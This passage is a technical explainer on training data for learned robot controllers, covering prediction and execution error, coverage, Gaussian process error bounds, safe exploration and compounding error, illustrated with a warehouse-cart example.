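# Collecting new training examples to reduce the errors of learned controllers in physical systems

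## Learned controllers, their prediction errors and the data they are trained on

A learned controller is a control rule that engineers fit to recorded data instead of writing by hand. It turns sensor readings into the actions of a physical system, such as the joint movements of a robot arm or the steering of a vehicle. Learned controllers make most of their mistakes in situations with few recorded examples, so engineers keep collecting more examples, first during training and later while the machine is in use. Some examples reduce errors far more than others, and each additional example helps less as the collection grows. When a person supervises the machine and steps in when it goes wrong, the outcome also depends on how well that person catches the remaining mistakes.

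### The control loop

A controller works in a closed loop with the machine. The *state* is the machine's physical condition at one moment, together with anything in its surroundings that affects its motion. Sensors measure part of the state, and these measurements are the *observation*. The controller uses the observation to compute an *action*, a command to the motors. The action changes the state, the sensors take new measurements, and the controller computes the next action. This return of results to the controller is called *feedback*, and it lets the controller correct for unforeseen disturbances.

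Suppose a warehouse cart has to stay in the middle of an aisle between two racks. Its state includes its distance from the centre line, its heading, its speed, the weight of its load and the grip of the floor. The observation comes from a forward camera and wheel sensors, which don't measure load or grip. The action is a steering angle, which the controller updates ten times a second. When a bump throws the cart 5 cm to the left, the left rack appears closer in the next image, and the controller steers right.

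### Policies and dynamics models

A *policy* is a learned controller that maps an observation directly to an action. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, a probability distribution over actions given the observation at time $t$. For a robot arm, the observation $o_t$ typically combines camera images, a written instruction and the arm's joint readings. $A_t$ is often a chunk of several future actions, which the robot carries out before running the policy again.

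A training example for a policy is an observation paired with the right action. For the cart, that means a camera image and the steering angle that a skilled driver chose at that instant. One recording yields hundreds of pairs. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, set aside 25 recordings of a robot arm, which at 30 frames a second came to 13,372 frames, about 535 each. Because neighbouring frames are nearly alike, the number of recordings is a better guide to a data set's variety than the number of frames.

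A vision-language-action model is a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its developers start from a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot recordings. Kadam and Parsa count about 10,000 hours of these recordings for π0 and tens of thousands for the later π*0.6.

The other main kind of learned controller contains a *dynamics model*, a learned prediction of the next state from the present state and action. The model does not choose actions. A planner tries out candidate action sequences on it, picks the one with the best predicted result, carries out the first action and plans afresh from the next observation, a scheme that engineers call model predictive control. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, write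 the true dynamics as

$$s_{t+1} = h(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, $h$ a physics model that the engineers already have and $g$ the part it gets wrong. Only $g$ has to come from data. For the cart, $h$ would hold the geometry of steering, and $g$ would take in tyre slip and the effect of the load. Their statistical model returns an estimate of $g$ for every state and action, along with a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as observations accumulate nearby.

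Here each training example consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. No expert has to supply the correct answer, because it is the cart's position a tenth of a second after it steers. A clumsy steering command therefore makes as valid an example as a good one, although a policy trained to copy that command would learn to steer clumsily.

### Prediction error and execution error

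*Prediction error* is the gap between the model's output and the correct one at a single step. If the skilled driver would steer 2 degrees to the right and the policy outputs 1.5, the prediction error is half a degree. If the dynamics model predicts that the cart will be 4 cm from the centre line and it ends up 4.6 cm away, the error is 6 mm. *Execution error* is the loss in task performance when the controller runs in closed loop, such as how far the cart strays from the middle over a whole aisle or the share of runs that end with the cart hitting a rack.

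The same prediction error can lead to very different execution errors. Suppose the policy steers back by 0.1 degree for every centimetre of offset, but always errs by half a degree to the left. The cart settles 5 cm left of the middle, where the steering correction cancels the error. A policy that never learned to steer back, because every recorded run kept close to the centre line, may have the same half-degree prediction error on those recordings, but its cart ends up in the shelves. Because the controller's own actions determine the next state, small errors can also build up over a run.

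Cowling's experiment shows that a policy can have low prediction error and still fail on a real machine. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 recordings of one task, in which a low-cost arm picks up a green ball and drops it in a basket. Cowling then measured the policies' prediction error on 25 recordings kept out of training and compared it with their success in 930 runs on the arm. The type with the lowest error, a Diffusion Policy (which generates its actions by removing noise step by step), succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96 percent of its runs, the arm never left its rest position. The recordings began with idle moments before the operator moved, and in those frames the correct action was to hold still. When Cowling cut the idle moments out of the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, an improvement that the measured errors had not indicated.

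Part of that inverted ranking comes from how the errors were measured. Errors grow as policies predict further ahead, and the policies predicted different distances ahead. But two of them, SmolVLA and π0.5, predicted equally far, and after 200 recordings their errors were almost the same (4.98 and 5.11, in the units of the arm's joints) while their success rates were 38 and 73 percent. Among the SmolVLA runs in which the arm did start, lower error correlated closely with higher success. These results come from one task on one arm, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere, but they show that a low prediction error does not prove that a controller works.

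### Coverage and the region of reliability

*Coverage* is how well the recorded examples represent the situations that arise when the controller is in operation. One simple measure is the distance from a new situation to the nearest example. In Cowling's data, the median distance from a new ball position to the nearest training position was 19 mm with 12 recordings and 5 mm with 200. When a careful driver records the cart's runs, most examples come from the centre of the aisle and very few from its margins.

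The *region of reliability* is the set of states and actions in which prediction error stays below what the task can tolerate. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, give this idea an exact form for dynamics models. Their "trusted domain" is a set in which the true next state $f(s,a)$ and the predicted one $g(s,a)$ (here the whole prediction) differ by at most a fixed amount:

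$$\lVert f(s,a) - g(s,a) \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

One method builds a region from balls around the training examples, because its bound on the error grows with the distance to the nearest example, and its planner keeps the machine inside that region. The method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The region contains pairs of states and actions, so at the same spot in an aisle, a gentle turn can fall inside it and a sharp turn outside.

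### Where the examples come from

The first examples are usually *demonstrations*, recordings of a person doing the task from start to finish, often by remote control of the robot (teleoperation). The person's actions serve as the labels, and their time is most of the cost. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) spent 36 to 65 seconds of operator time, including resets and pauses, on each recording of 11 to 28 seconds. With the help of an AI model, they roughly estimated the labour cost in North America at 290 dollars per usable hour of data, with a range of 190 to 520 dollars depending on their assumptions. A full-service quote from China came to about 117 dollars. The cost grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. At 48 seconds each, as in *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), 150 demonstrations take two hours.

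The amount of data needed also depends on the operator's skill. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared experienced and inexperienced operators on a simulated task, placing a square nut on a rod. Inexperienced operators had to record 1.55 times as many demonstrations for the trained policies to reach the same success rate within 25 seconds. Each of their demonstrations also took 1.93 times as long, so their total recording time was about three times as long. Most of the extra demonstrations were needed because the policies copied the operators' slowness, and with a limit of 100 seconds the factor fell from 1.55 to 1.11.

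Simulation can now replace some of this work. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an AI coding agent rebuilds the task in a simulator. The simulator supplies the actions for each recording, and a video model makes the images look real. Policies that learned five tasks from these recordings alone succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on the real robot, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated recordings. The system's first hour of data for a task cost about 107 dollars on average.

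*Deliberate experiments* are mostly used to train dynamics models. Engineers, or the controller itself, choose actions to learn how the machine responds, and the measured response is the label. These experiments take machine time and cause wear. They can also be dangerous, because the most informative states are those in which the model is still poor. Koller and colleagues allow an action only if the planner can also find a way back to a safe set of states, where a simple backup controller takes over. In their driving example, the safe set is a small region in the centre of the lane. The cart could use the same method.

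Once the machine is in use, every run leaves a *log*. Each logged step is a complete example for a dynamics model and takes almost no extra work to collect. For a policy, the step lacks a label, because the log records the action the controller took but not whether it was the right one. Logs have the advantage of being *on-policy data*, recorded in the states that the controller itself reaches. A *fleet*, several robots or vehicles that run a shared policy and pool their data, produces many logs. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a fleet of 16 two-armed robots.

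In a *takeover*, a human supervisor temporarily replaces the controller's actions with their own, and the recorded human actions form a *correction*. A correction provides training labels for the situation that caused trouble. Collecting corrections requires the supervisor to pay attention even through long stretches in which nothing happens, and it yields data only if they step in.

*Outcome labels* mark a run as a success or a failure. A person or an automatic check assigns them after the run ends. Wang and colleagues' system scores each run 1 for success and 0 for anything else. These labels are easy to collect and let training use failed runs that a policy should not imitate, but they contain very little information. Some of the system's tasks, such as brewing tea, take three to five minutes, and a single label at the end does not show which of the many actions caused a failure. The learning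 algorithm has to estimate that from many runs.

### Errors that more data can and cannot remove

Collecting more training examples reduces errors caused by having too few. If the cart has carried heavy loads on only three recorded runs, thirty more will improve its steering under load. Cowling found that going from 12 recordings to 200 cut action error by 31 to 40 percent for every type of policy, while ten times as much training on the same 12 recordings cut it by at most 4 percent. Statisticians call the uncertainty that more data can remove epistemic and the rest aleatoric.

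Sensor noise causes prediction errors that more training data cannot remove. If the cart's position reading jitters by a centimetre, no number of recordings will make predictions of the next reading more accurate than that.

A missing sensor has much the same effect. The cart does not measure its load, so the same image and steering angle can lead to different positions, and the difference looks like noise. With a load sensor, the model could account for it. But *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that adding inputs reduces the irremovable part of the uncertainty and increases the removable part, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. Adding the sensor also requires new recordings, since the old ones lack its readings.

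The form of the model can also cause errors. A rule in which the cart's turn is strictly proportional to the steering angle cannot describe a tyre that grips up to a point and then slides. Training on more data will only bring the model closer to the best proportional rule. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that a bad choice of model can give a wrong result even with infinite data.

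Controllers can also make errors because their surroundings have changed since the training data were recorded. After the warehouse recoats its floor, the old runs describe a surface that no longer exists. Even changes that look trivial to a person can cause errors. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light reduced the success rate of policies trained on teleoperated data from 84 in 100 to 46 in 100. More recordings of the old scene do not reduce such errors, but recordings of the new one can.

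Whether data can remove an error depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a deliberately simple example. All training examples come from one situation, where the correct answer is a coin flip. In a second situation, a hidden switch determines the answer, and the coin flips give no information about the switch. The uncertainty about the second situation therefore stays at exactly one bit however many examples of the first are collected, but a single example from the second removes it entirely. A warehouse cart with a million runs in dry aisles and none in the icy cold store has a similar but less extreme problem, because runs on a dry floor do reveal something about how the cart handles on ice.

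Young also works out the intermediate case, where the second situation occasionally appears in the ordinary data. If it accounts for one example in 10,000, at least a quarter of the removable uncertainty remains, on average, after 5,000 examples. A few runs deliberately recorded in the cold store would remove more of it than those 5,000 examples.

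## How new examples enlarge the region where a model is reliable

If a machine's behaviour does not change too abruptly between neighbouring states, measuring it in one state also narrows down how it could behave in nearby ones. Engineers use this to work out how far from each training example they can trust a dynamics model, and where to measure next.

### What one measurement settles

Suppose the floor of the warehouse slopes a little, so that the cart drifts sideways, and the drift varies along the aisle. The engineers want a model that predicts the drift to within 0.1 cm/s. From the way the floor was built, they know that the drift changes by at most 2 cm/s per metre. A function $f$ with such a limit is *Lipschitz continuous*, and the limit is its Lipschitz constant $L$:

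$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If a noise-free measurement gives a drift of 0.7 cm/s at one point, the drift 3 cm away lies between 0.64 and 0.76 cm/s. At 5 cm, the drift can differ from the measured value by up to 0.1 cm/s, which is the tolerance. Each measurement therefore gives the drift to within the tolerance for 5 cm on either side, so 100 evenly spaced measurements cover a 10 m aisle.

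A new measurement adds most when it is far from the old ones. It lengthens the covered stretch by only 2 cm if it is 2 cm from an old measurement, and by the full 10 cm if it is 10 cm away. The count of 100 applies to the worst case, in which neighbouring readings are alike. Two readings 20 cm apart that differ by 0.4 cm/s determine the drift everywhere between them, because the drift can change that much over 20 cm only by following a straight line at the steepest permitted slope.

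The drift probably also depends on speed and steering angle. Suppose the engineers scale both to a range of 10 units, to match the 10 metres of aisle, and the drift changes by at most 2 cm/s per unit of change in whichever input changes most. Each measurement then covers a cube with sides of 0.1 units, so the engineers need 100 × 100 × 100 measurements, or a million. Halving the tolerance halves the sides of the cube and multiplies the number of measurements by eight.

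With ordinary straight-line distance, each measurement covers a ball instead of a cube, and balls have to overlap to leave no gaps. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, use an upper limit on the covering number $M$, the smallest number of balls of radius $\tau$ that cover a cube with sides of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions:

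$$M \le \left(\frac{r\sqrt{d}}{2\tau}\right)^{d}.$$

For the aisle this again gives 100, and for the three inputs about 5.2 million.

The ball positions on Cowling's table vary in two dimensions, so the distance to the nearest example should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recordings. Scaling the distance for 12 recordings this way gives a prediction of 4.7 mm for 200, close to the 5 mm that Cowling measured.

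Noise shrinks the region that each measurement covers. If a reading of the drift can be off by 0.05 cm/s, that error uses up half the tolerance, and the reading covers only 2.5 cm on each side. If the noise exceeds the tolerance, a single reading covers nothing, and the engineers have to combine several.

### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method that combines noisy readings and calculates an uncertainty for every point, including points where nobody has measured. It starts from a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* $k(x,x')$ sets the covariance between the values at two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

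$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of the function and the length scale $\ell$ is the distance over which its values stay similar. For the cart, let $\sigma_f$ be 1 cm/s and $\ell$ half a metre. The slope of the drift then has a standard deviation of $\sigma_f/\ell$, or 2 cm/s per metre, so the earlier upper limit has become a typical value.

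After $N$ readings $y_N$ with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the distribution has a new mean and variance at every point $x$. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, write them as

$$\mu_N(x) = k_N(x)^T (K_N + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y_N,$$

$$\sigma_N^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_N(x)^T (K_N + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_N(x).$$

$K_N$ holds the covariances between the measured points, and $k_N(x)$ those between the measured points and $x$. The mean $\mu_N$ is the model's prediction, a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is $k(x,x)$, the uncertainty before any data, minus the uncertainty that the readings remove. Once the engineers have chosen the kernel and the noise level, the variance depends only on where they measured, not on the values of the readings.

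For a single reading at $x_1$, the variance simplifies to

$$\sigma_1^2(x) = \sigma_f^2 - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

With noise of 0.1 cm/s, the cart's figures come out as follows. Before the first reading, the uncertainty is 1 cm/s everywhere.

| Distance from the measured point | Uncertainty σ after 1 reading (cm/s) | After 100 readings at the same point (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
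| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 5 cm | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 50 cm | 0.797 | 0.795 |
| 1 m | 0.991 | 0.991 |

Repeating the measurement removes nearly all the uncertainty at that spot and almost none of it half a metre away.

Lederer and colleagues' 2021 paper contains a general bound that separates the effect of distance from that of repetition. It applies to kernels that depend only on distance and decrease with it. If $n_\rho$ readings lie within a distance $\rho$ of the point $x$, then

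$$\sigma_N^2(x) \le k(0) - \frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0) + \sigma_n^2/n_\rho}.$$

Closer readings raise $k(\rho)$, and more readings average out the noise. Engineers choose the radius $\rho$. A wider radius includes more readings, but the bound is computed as if all of them lay at its edge. For the squared exponential kernel and readings spread evenly along a line, Lederer and colleagues find that the best radius makes the bound on the variance fall as $N^{-2/3}$. If the density of readings shrinks to zero towards the point of interest, the bound falls only as $N^{-1/2}$. A thousand times as many readings then reduce the bound by a factor of about 32 instead of 100.

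The *information gain* of a reading is how much it reduces uncertainty about the whole function. In bits, it equals $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2(x)/\sigma_n^2)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty just before the reading and $\sigma_n$ is the noise. The cart's first reading yields 3.3 bits. A second reading would yield 0.5 bits at the same spot, or 3.0 bits half a metre away. If the noise is the same everywhere, the next reading is therefore most informative where $\sigma(x)$ is largest.

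### From uncertainty to an error bound

The true drift can differ from the prediction by more than one standard deviation. To guarantee a region of reliability, engineers need a multiplier $\beta$ such that, with high probability,

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

at every point at once. There are two main ways to choose it, and they rest on different assumptions about $f$.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, a forerunner of their 2019 paper, use

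$$\beta_n = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ describes the noise, $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and $\gamma_n$ is the largest information gain that $n$ readings could yield. $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$, which measures how complicated $f$ is relative to the kernel. Finding $\gamma_n$ exactly is computationally infeasible in general, but engineers can approximate it by repeatedly picking the most informative reading. For many common kernels, $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$.

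In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) object that $B$ and $\gamma_n$ are so hard to calculate that engineers usually replace them with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. They assume instead that $f$ is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that it is Lipschitz continuous. Their bound is

$$|f(x) - \mu_N(x)| \le \sqrt{2\ln\frac{M(\tau)}{\delta}}\;\sigma_N(x) + c(\tau).$$

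The proof lays a grid over the region. At each grid point, the normal distribution gives the probability of a large error, and adding up these probabilities over all $M(\tau)$ points produces the logarithm. Between grid points, the limits on how fast $f$, $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ can change keep the additional error below $c(\tau)$. Refining the grid can make $c(\tau)$ as small as needed, while the multiplier grows very slowly.

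The covering number, which made the Lipschitz method need so many readings, now appears inside a logarithm. With a grid radius of 0.1 mm and a failure probability of 1 percent, the aisle has a covering number of at most 50,000, and the multiplier is 5.6. With three inputs, the covering number rises to about 650 trillion, but the multiplier rises only to 8.8. Extra inputs still require many more readings, because $\sigma$ has to be small throughout a larger space. On the aisle, $\sigma$ has to fall to 0.018 cm/s to keep the drift error below 0.1 cm/s. That takes about 31 readings at an isolated point, and fewer where neighbouring readings help.

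As data accumulate, the proof requires an ever finer grid, so the multiplier slowly grows. The error bound goes to zero only if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than the multiplier grows. Lederer and colleagues proved in 2021 that the largest error in the whole region vanishes if $\sigma_N(x)$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{\log N}$ at every point, which is a very slow rate. They compare this condition with two earlier bounds based on information gain. With three inputs and a squared exponential kernel, the less demanding of the two would require $1/(\log N)^2$. The new condition is hard to meet at every point, because $\sigma$ keeps its initial value in a corner that the machine never visits.

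### From prediction error to tracking error

A controller can use the model to cancel the predicted drift and leave the rest to feedback. Only the error of the model then disturbs the machine. Suppose the cart's feedback steers it back at $k$ cm/s for every centimetre of offset $e$. The offset changes at the rate

$$\dot e = -k e + f(x) - \mu(x).$$

If the model's error never exceeds $\eta$, the offset settles within $\eta/k$. With $k = 0.5$ and a drift error of 0.1 cm/s, the cart stays within 2 mm of the centre line. With no model and a drift of 2 cm/s, it could settle 4 cm away. Stronger feedback would also reduce the offset, but ten times the accuracy would require feedback ten times as strong. Lederer and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that, with suitable data, the necessary strength grows only with the square root of a logarithm.

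The 2021 paper proves a corresponding result for systems with several state variables. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the tracking error (the distance between the actual and the desired path) ends up inside a set that shrinks as $\sigma$ falls. Lederer and colleagues simulated a system with two state variables that had to follow a sine wave. In one run, 25 readings covered only about half of the space. The guaranteed set was small where $\sigma$ was low and much larger where data were missing. They then spread $N = 4m^2$ readings over an even grid, increasing $m$ from 1 to 50 and thus $N$ from 4 to 10,000. Both the tracking error and its guaranteed bound fell as the grid became denser.

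For $d$ state variables and $N$ readings, the theory guarantees that the bound shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}\,N^{-1/(2d+2)}$. With two variables the exponent is $-1/6$, so even ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound at this rate takes 64 times as many readings. In simulation the bound fell faster, but it was much larger than the actual error, partly because it was required to hold with 99 percent probability.

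Many of those readings are unnecessary for the task. Lederer and colleagues bound the tracking error using only the density of readings along the desired path. Their bound is inversely proportional to the square root of this density, so quadrupling the density halves the bound. But when readings are drawn evenly from a space with two variables, most land far from the path, and the density along it grows only with the cube root of their number. Quadrupling the density then takes 64 times as many readings.

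The remedy is to collect data along the intended path in repeated runs. In each run, the controller follows the path with its current model and records readings, which the previous run's error bound guarantees will lie close enough to the path to be useful. The engineers then refit the model and repeat until the bound meets their target. Each run shrinks the bound by at least a fixed factor. The simulation used a factor of 0.95, which guarantees that the bound halves within 14 runs. The bound fell faster than guaranteed for the first ten runs, when even one more reading made a large difference, and then at about the guaranteed rate. Later runs need more readings, in the worst case eight times as many each time the bound halves. The overall guarantee also weakens with each run, because each adds a chance that the error exceeds the bound. If that chance is 1 percent per run, the guaranteed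 probability that the bound holds through all 14 runs is 86 percent.

How useful a reading is depends on the control input as well as on where the machine was. If the unknown part of the dynamics is $f(x) + g(x)u$, a drift plus an effect of the control input $u$, each reading measures the sum of the two. *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control* (Lederer, Capone and colleagues, 2020) shows that readings with small inputs are best for learning $f$ and readings with large inputs are best for learning $g$. The cart would have to roll with its wheels nearly straight to provide data on the drift and turn sharply to provide data on how well it steers, and ordinary runs may include too little of either.

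They also propose a measure of where data are missing, the ρ-gap. It compares the distance from a state to the nearest useful readings with the distance that the desired accuracy allows. Unlike information gain, which rates a data set as a whole, the ρ-gap takes account of where the task needs accuracy. In a simulation with 1,000 readings along a path, the error bound peaked at a place that had readings, because those readings were taken with large control inputs and so gave little information about the drift.

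### Expanding the region safely

The most informative readings are often the most dangerous to take, so methods for safe exploration expand the region step by step:

1. Start in a set of states where a simple backup controller keeps the machine safe, and collect the first readings there.
2. Fit the model and calculate its error bound.
3. Find the states and actions from which the machine can still return to the safe set with high probability. Take the next reading where $\sigma$ is largest among them.
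4. Refit the model. With less uncertainty, the machine can provably return from more states, so go back to step 3.

The difficult part is proving that the machine can return to the safe set. Koller and colleagues' planner predicts an ellipsoid of possible states for each future step. It computes each ellipsoid from the previous one by applying a linear approximation of the physics model and adding the learned correction. It then enlarges the result to allow for three errors: the uncertainty $\beta\sigma$ of the correction, the curvature that the linear approximation ignores, and the variation of the unknown part within the ellipsoid. A plan is acceptable only if the ellipsoids stay within the machine's limits and the last one lies entirely inside the safe set. If the planner finds no acceptable new plan at the next step, the machine can carry out the rest of the old one, which still ends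 in the safe set.

Suppose the backup controller can hold the cart within 10 cm of the centre line, and the planner is set to try a higher speed, at which the drift is uncertain by 2 cm/s. Without feedback during the trial, the cart's position is uncertain by 10 cm after 5 seconds, so the trial can last at most 5 seconds. Once readings from short trials have reduced the uncertainty to 0.5 cm/s, the cart can spend 20 seconds at the new speed. The planner can now prove that there is a way back from a larger set of states and actions, although the backup controller still covers the same strip.

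Koller and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep upright. The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its limits for the entire operating time. This guarantee requires a safe set and a backup controller from the start, which Koller and colleagues acknowledge are difficult to find for general systems.

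A related approach enlarges the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the controller itself brings the machine back to its target. Engineers choose a function $V$ that measures how far the machine is from the target and check whether $V$ decreases over time. Lederer and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, split the rate of change of $V$ into a part that follows from the model's prediction and an uncertain part that grows with $\sigma$. Wherever the predicted decrease is larger than the uncertain part, $V$ falls with high probability. More data shrink the uncertain part, so more states pass the check. The proven region is the largest set of the form $V(x) \le v$ in which all states pass, except those in a small neighbourhood of the target. A single gap in the data can therefore limit how far the region extends in every direction.

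Safe expansion can also stop too early. If an untested ramp separates two halls and the planner cannot prove that the cart can return from it, then even if the ramp is harmless, the cart will not collect data in the second hall until someone drives it across.

### When the assumptions fail

Lederer and colleagues tested their bounds only in simulation, where they could choose the unknown function and the noise. The robot arm test, which the introduction to the 2021 paper describes as an experiment, was also simulated. Such tests can show how cautious the bounds are, but not how often real machines violate the assumptions behind them.

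The most basic assumption is that engineers know how smooth the dynamics are. Two readings can prove that a Lipschitz constant is too small, but no finite number of readings can prove that it is large enough, because the function could jump between them. A joint in the floor, for example, could make the cart's drift jump. A wrong kernel can also make the calculated uncertainty too small. If the engineers set the length scale to 5 m when it is really 0.5 m, a single reading reduces the calculated uncertainty half a metre away to 0.14 cm/s, when it should be 0.80 cm/s.

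Koller and colleagues' bound also requires the limit $B$ on the norm of $f$. Lederer and colleagues (2021) point out that a suitable value can be hard to determine even when $f$ is known. With a squared exponential kernel, the assumption also admits only functions so smooth that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere else, which is a strong assumption for a warehouse floor.

Lederer and colleagues showed in 2019 how engineers who don't know a Lipschitz constant can calculate one from the kernel. The calculated constant holds with a chosen probability. It tends to be too large, but this matters little because it only affects the term $c(\tau)$, and a finer grid can offset that effect. The engineers must still choose the kernel, and choosing the wrong kernel will make the constant wrong too.

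Engineers usually fit the kernel's settings to the data, which works badly when the data come from an unrepresentative part of the space. The 2021 paper includes a deliberately difficult example. The function is practically zero on one half of its domain and has a steep slope on the other, and all 20 readings come from the flat half. An ordinary fit therefore yields settings suited to a flat function. Constraining the fit with rough limits on the function's size and slope made the error bound much more reliable over 1,000 repetitions. On a real machine, such limits have to come from physics or experience.

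The theorems also assume that the dynamics stay the same. The formula for the variance contains neither the values of the readings nor their dates, so after the warehouse recoats its floor, the model's predictions are wrong but its calculated uncertainty is as low as before. New readings lower it further even if they contradict the old ones. One remedy is to treat time as an additional input, so that old readings gradually lose their influence. With a length scale of 30 days, a month-old reading leaves an uncertainty of 0.80 cm/s even at the spot where the engineers took it. The region of reliability then shrinks unless fresh data keep coming in. Treating time as an input suits slow wear better than a new floor, which changes the dynamics abruptly.

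Another assumption is that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others. The cart's unmeasured load violates this assumption because it stays the same for a whole run and shifts all that run's readings in the same direction. Averaging a hundred readings from one run therefore doesn't remove the effect, although the formula assumes it does. A hundred readings from a hundred runs with different loads would come much closer to what the theorem requires. The 2021 theorem on tracking errors also requires exact measurements of the state and allows noise only in its rate of change. The paper's justification is that engineers usually estimate the rate from differences between successive measurements, which makes it far noisier than the state.

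The number of inputs is the hardest limit to overcome. Under the guaranteed rate for evenly spread readings, halving the error bound takes 64 times as many readings with two state variables and 1,024 times as many with four. For an arm with seven joints, which has 14 state variables (a position and a speed for each joint), it takes about a billion times as many. In the simulated test on a robot arm with two joints, Lederer and colleagues used 81 readings, one for every combination of three values for each of the four state variables. These were enough to guarantee that the arm would stay within a certain area. Ten values for each variable would have required 10,000 readings.

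Engineers can reduce the number of examples they need by collecting data only near the paths that the machine will follow, though the guarantee then applies only to those paths. A good physics model leaves less to learn from data. A kernel with a separate length scale for each input needs few readings along inputs that barely affect the output. These methods don't help much with a policy that acts on camera images, because each of an image's many thousands of pixels is an input.

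## Why small prediction errors grow when the controller acts

Engineers usually test a policy on demonstrations kept out of training, which measures its prediction error in the states that the expert visited. When the policy controls the machine, its first error moves the machine slightly away from those states. The policy then chooses its next action in a state with fewer examples nearby, so its next error is likely to be larger and to move the machine further away. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

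### Fifty steps in the aisle

Let $d_t$ be the cart's distance after $t$ steps from the path that the expert would have taken. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor $\lambda$, and that the policy's prediction error adds a further $\varepsilon$:

$$d_{t+1} = \lambda d_t + \varepsilon.$$

If the cart starts on the expert's path, its deviation after $t$ steps is $\varepsilon(\lambda^t-1)/(\lambda-1)$, or $t\varepsilon$ when $\lambda = 1$. With an error of 1 mm per step and ten steps a second, the cart deviates as follows:

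| λ | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.3 mm | about 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 98 mm | about 1.16 m |

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the deviation levels off at 10 mm, where the steering removes 1 mm at each step, as much as the new error adds. With $\lambda = 1$, the deviation grows by 1 mm at each step, and with $\lambda = 1.1$, it eventually doubles about every seven steps.

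More training data reduces $\varepsilon$, and halving $\varepsilon$ halves every figure in the table. But this doesn't always keep the cart within its limit for much longer. If the cart may stray by 5 cm, halving $\varepsilon$ extends a run from 50 steps to 100 when $\lambda = 1$, but only from about 19 to 25 when $\lambda = 1.1$.

The policy itself can push $\lambda$ above 1. Suppose the expert's steering would give $\lambda = 0.9$, but the policy's error grows with the deviation, from $\varepsilon$ on the expert's path to $\varepsilon + c\,d_t$ away from it. The recursion becomes

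$$d_{t+1} = (\lambda + c)\,d_t + \varepsilon.$$

If each centimetre of deviation adds 2 mm to the error, $c$ is 0.2 and the total factor is 1.1. The error measured on recordings from the centre of the aisle would still be only 1 mm.

### Bounds that count wrong actions

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a well-known limit on this growth in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the policy $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, its expected total cost $J$ satisfies

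$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The chance of at least one wrong action in a run is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a wrong action, the policy may be in states that the expert never visited, where nothing limits its error rate, so the bound includes the full cost at every remaining step. There are at most $T$ remaining steps, so the bound grows with $T^2$.

In some problems, one mistake leads to many more. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a policy predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as input. The formula for the expected number of mistakes corresponds to a process in which one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake reverses it. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 1.2 mistakes in 50 steps and 92 in 500. If mistakes did not carry over, the expected numbers would be 0.05 and 0.5.

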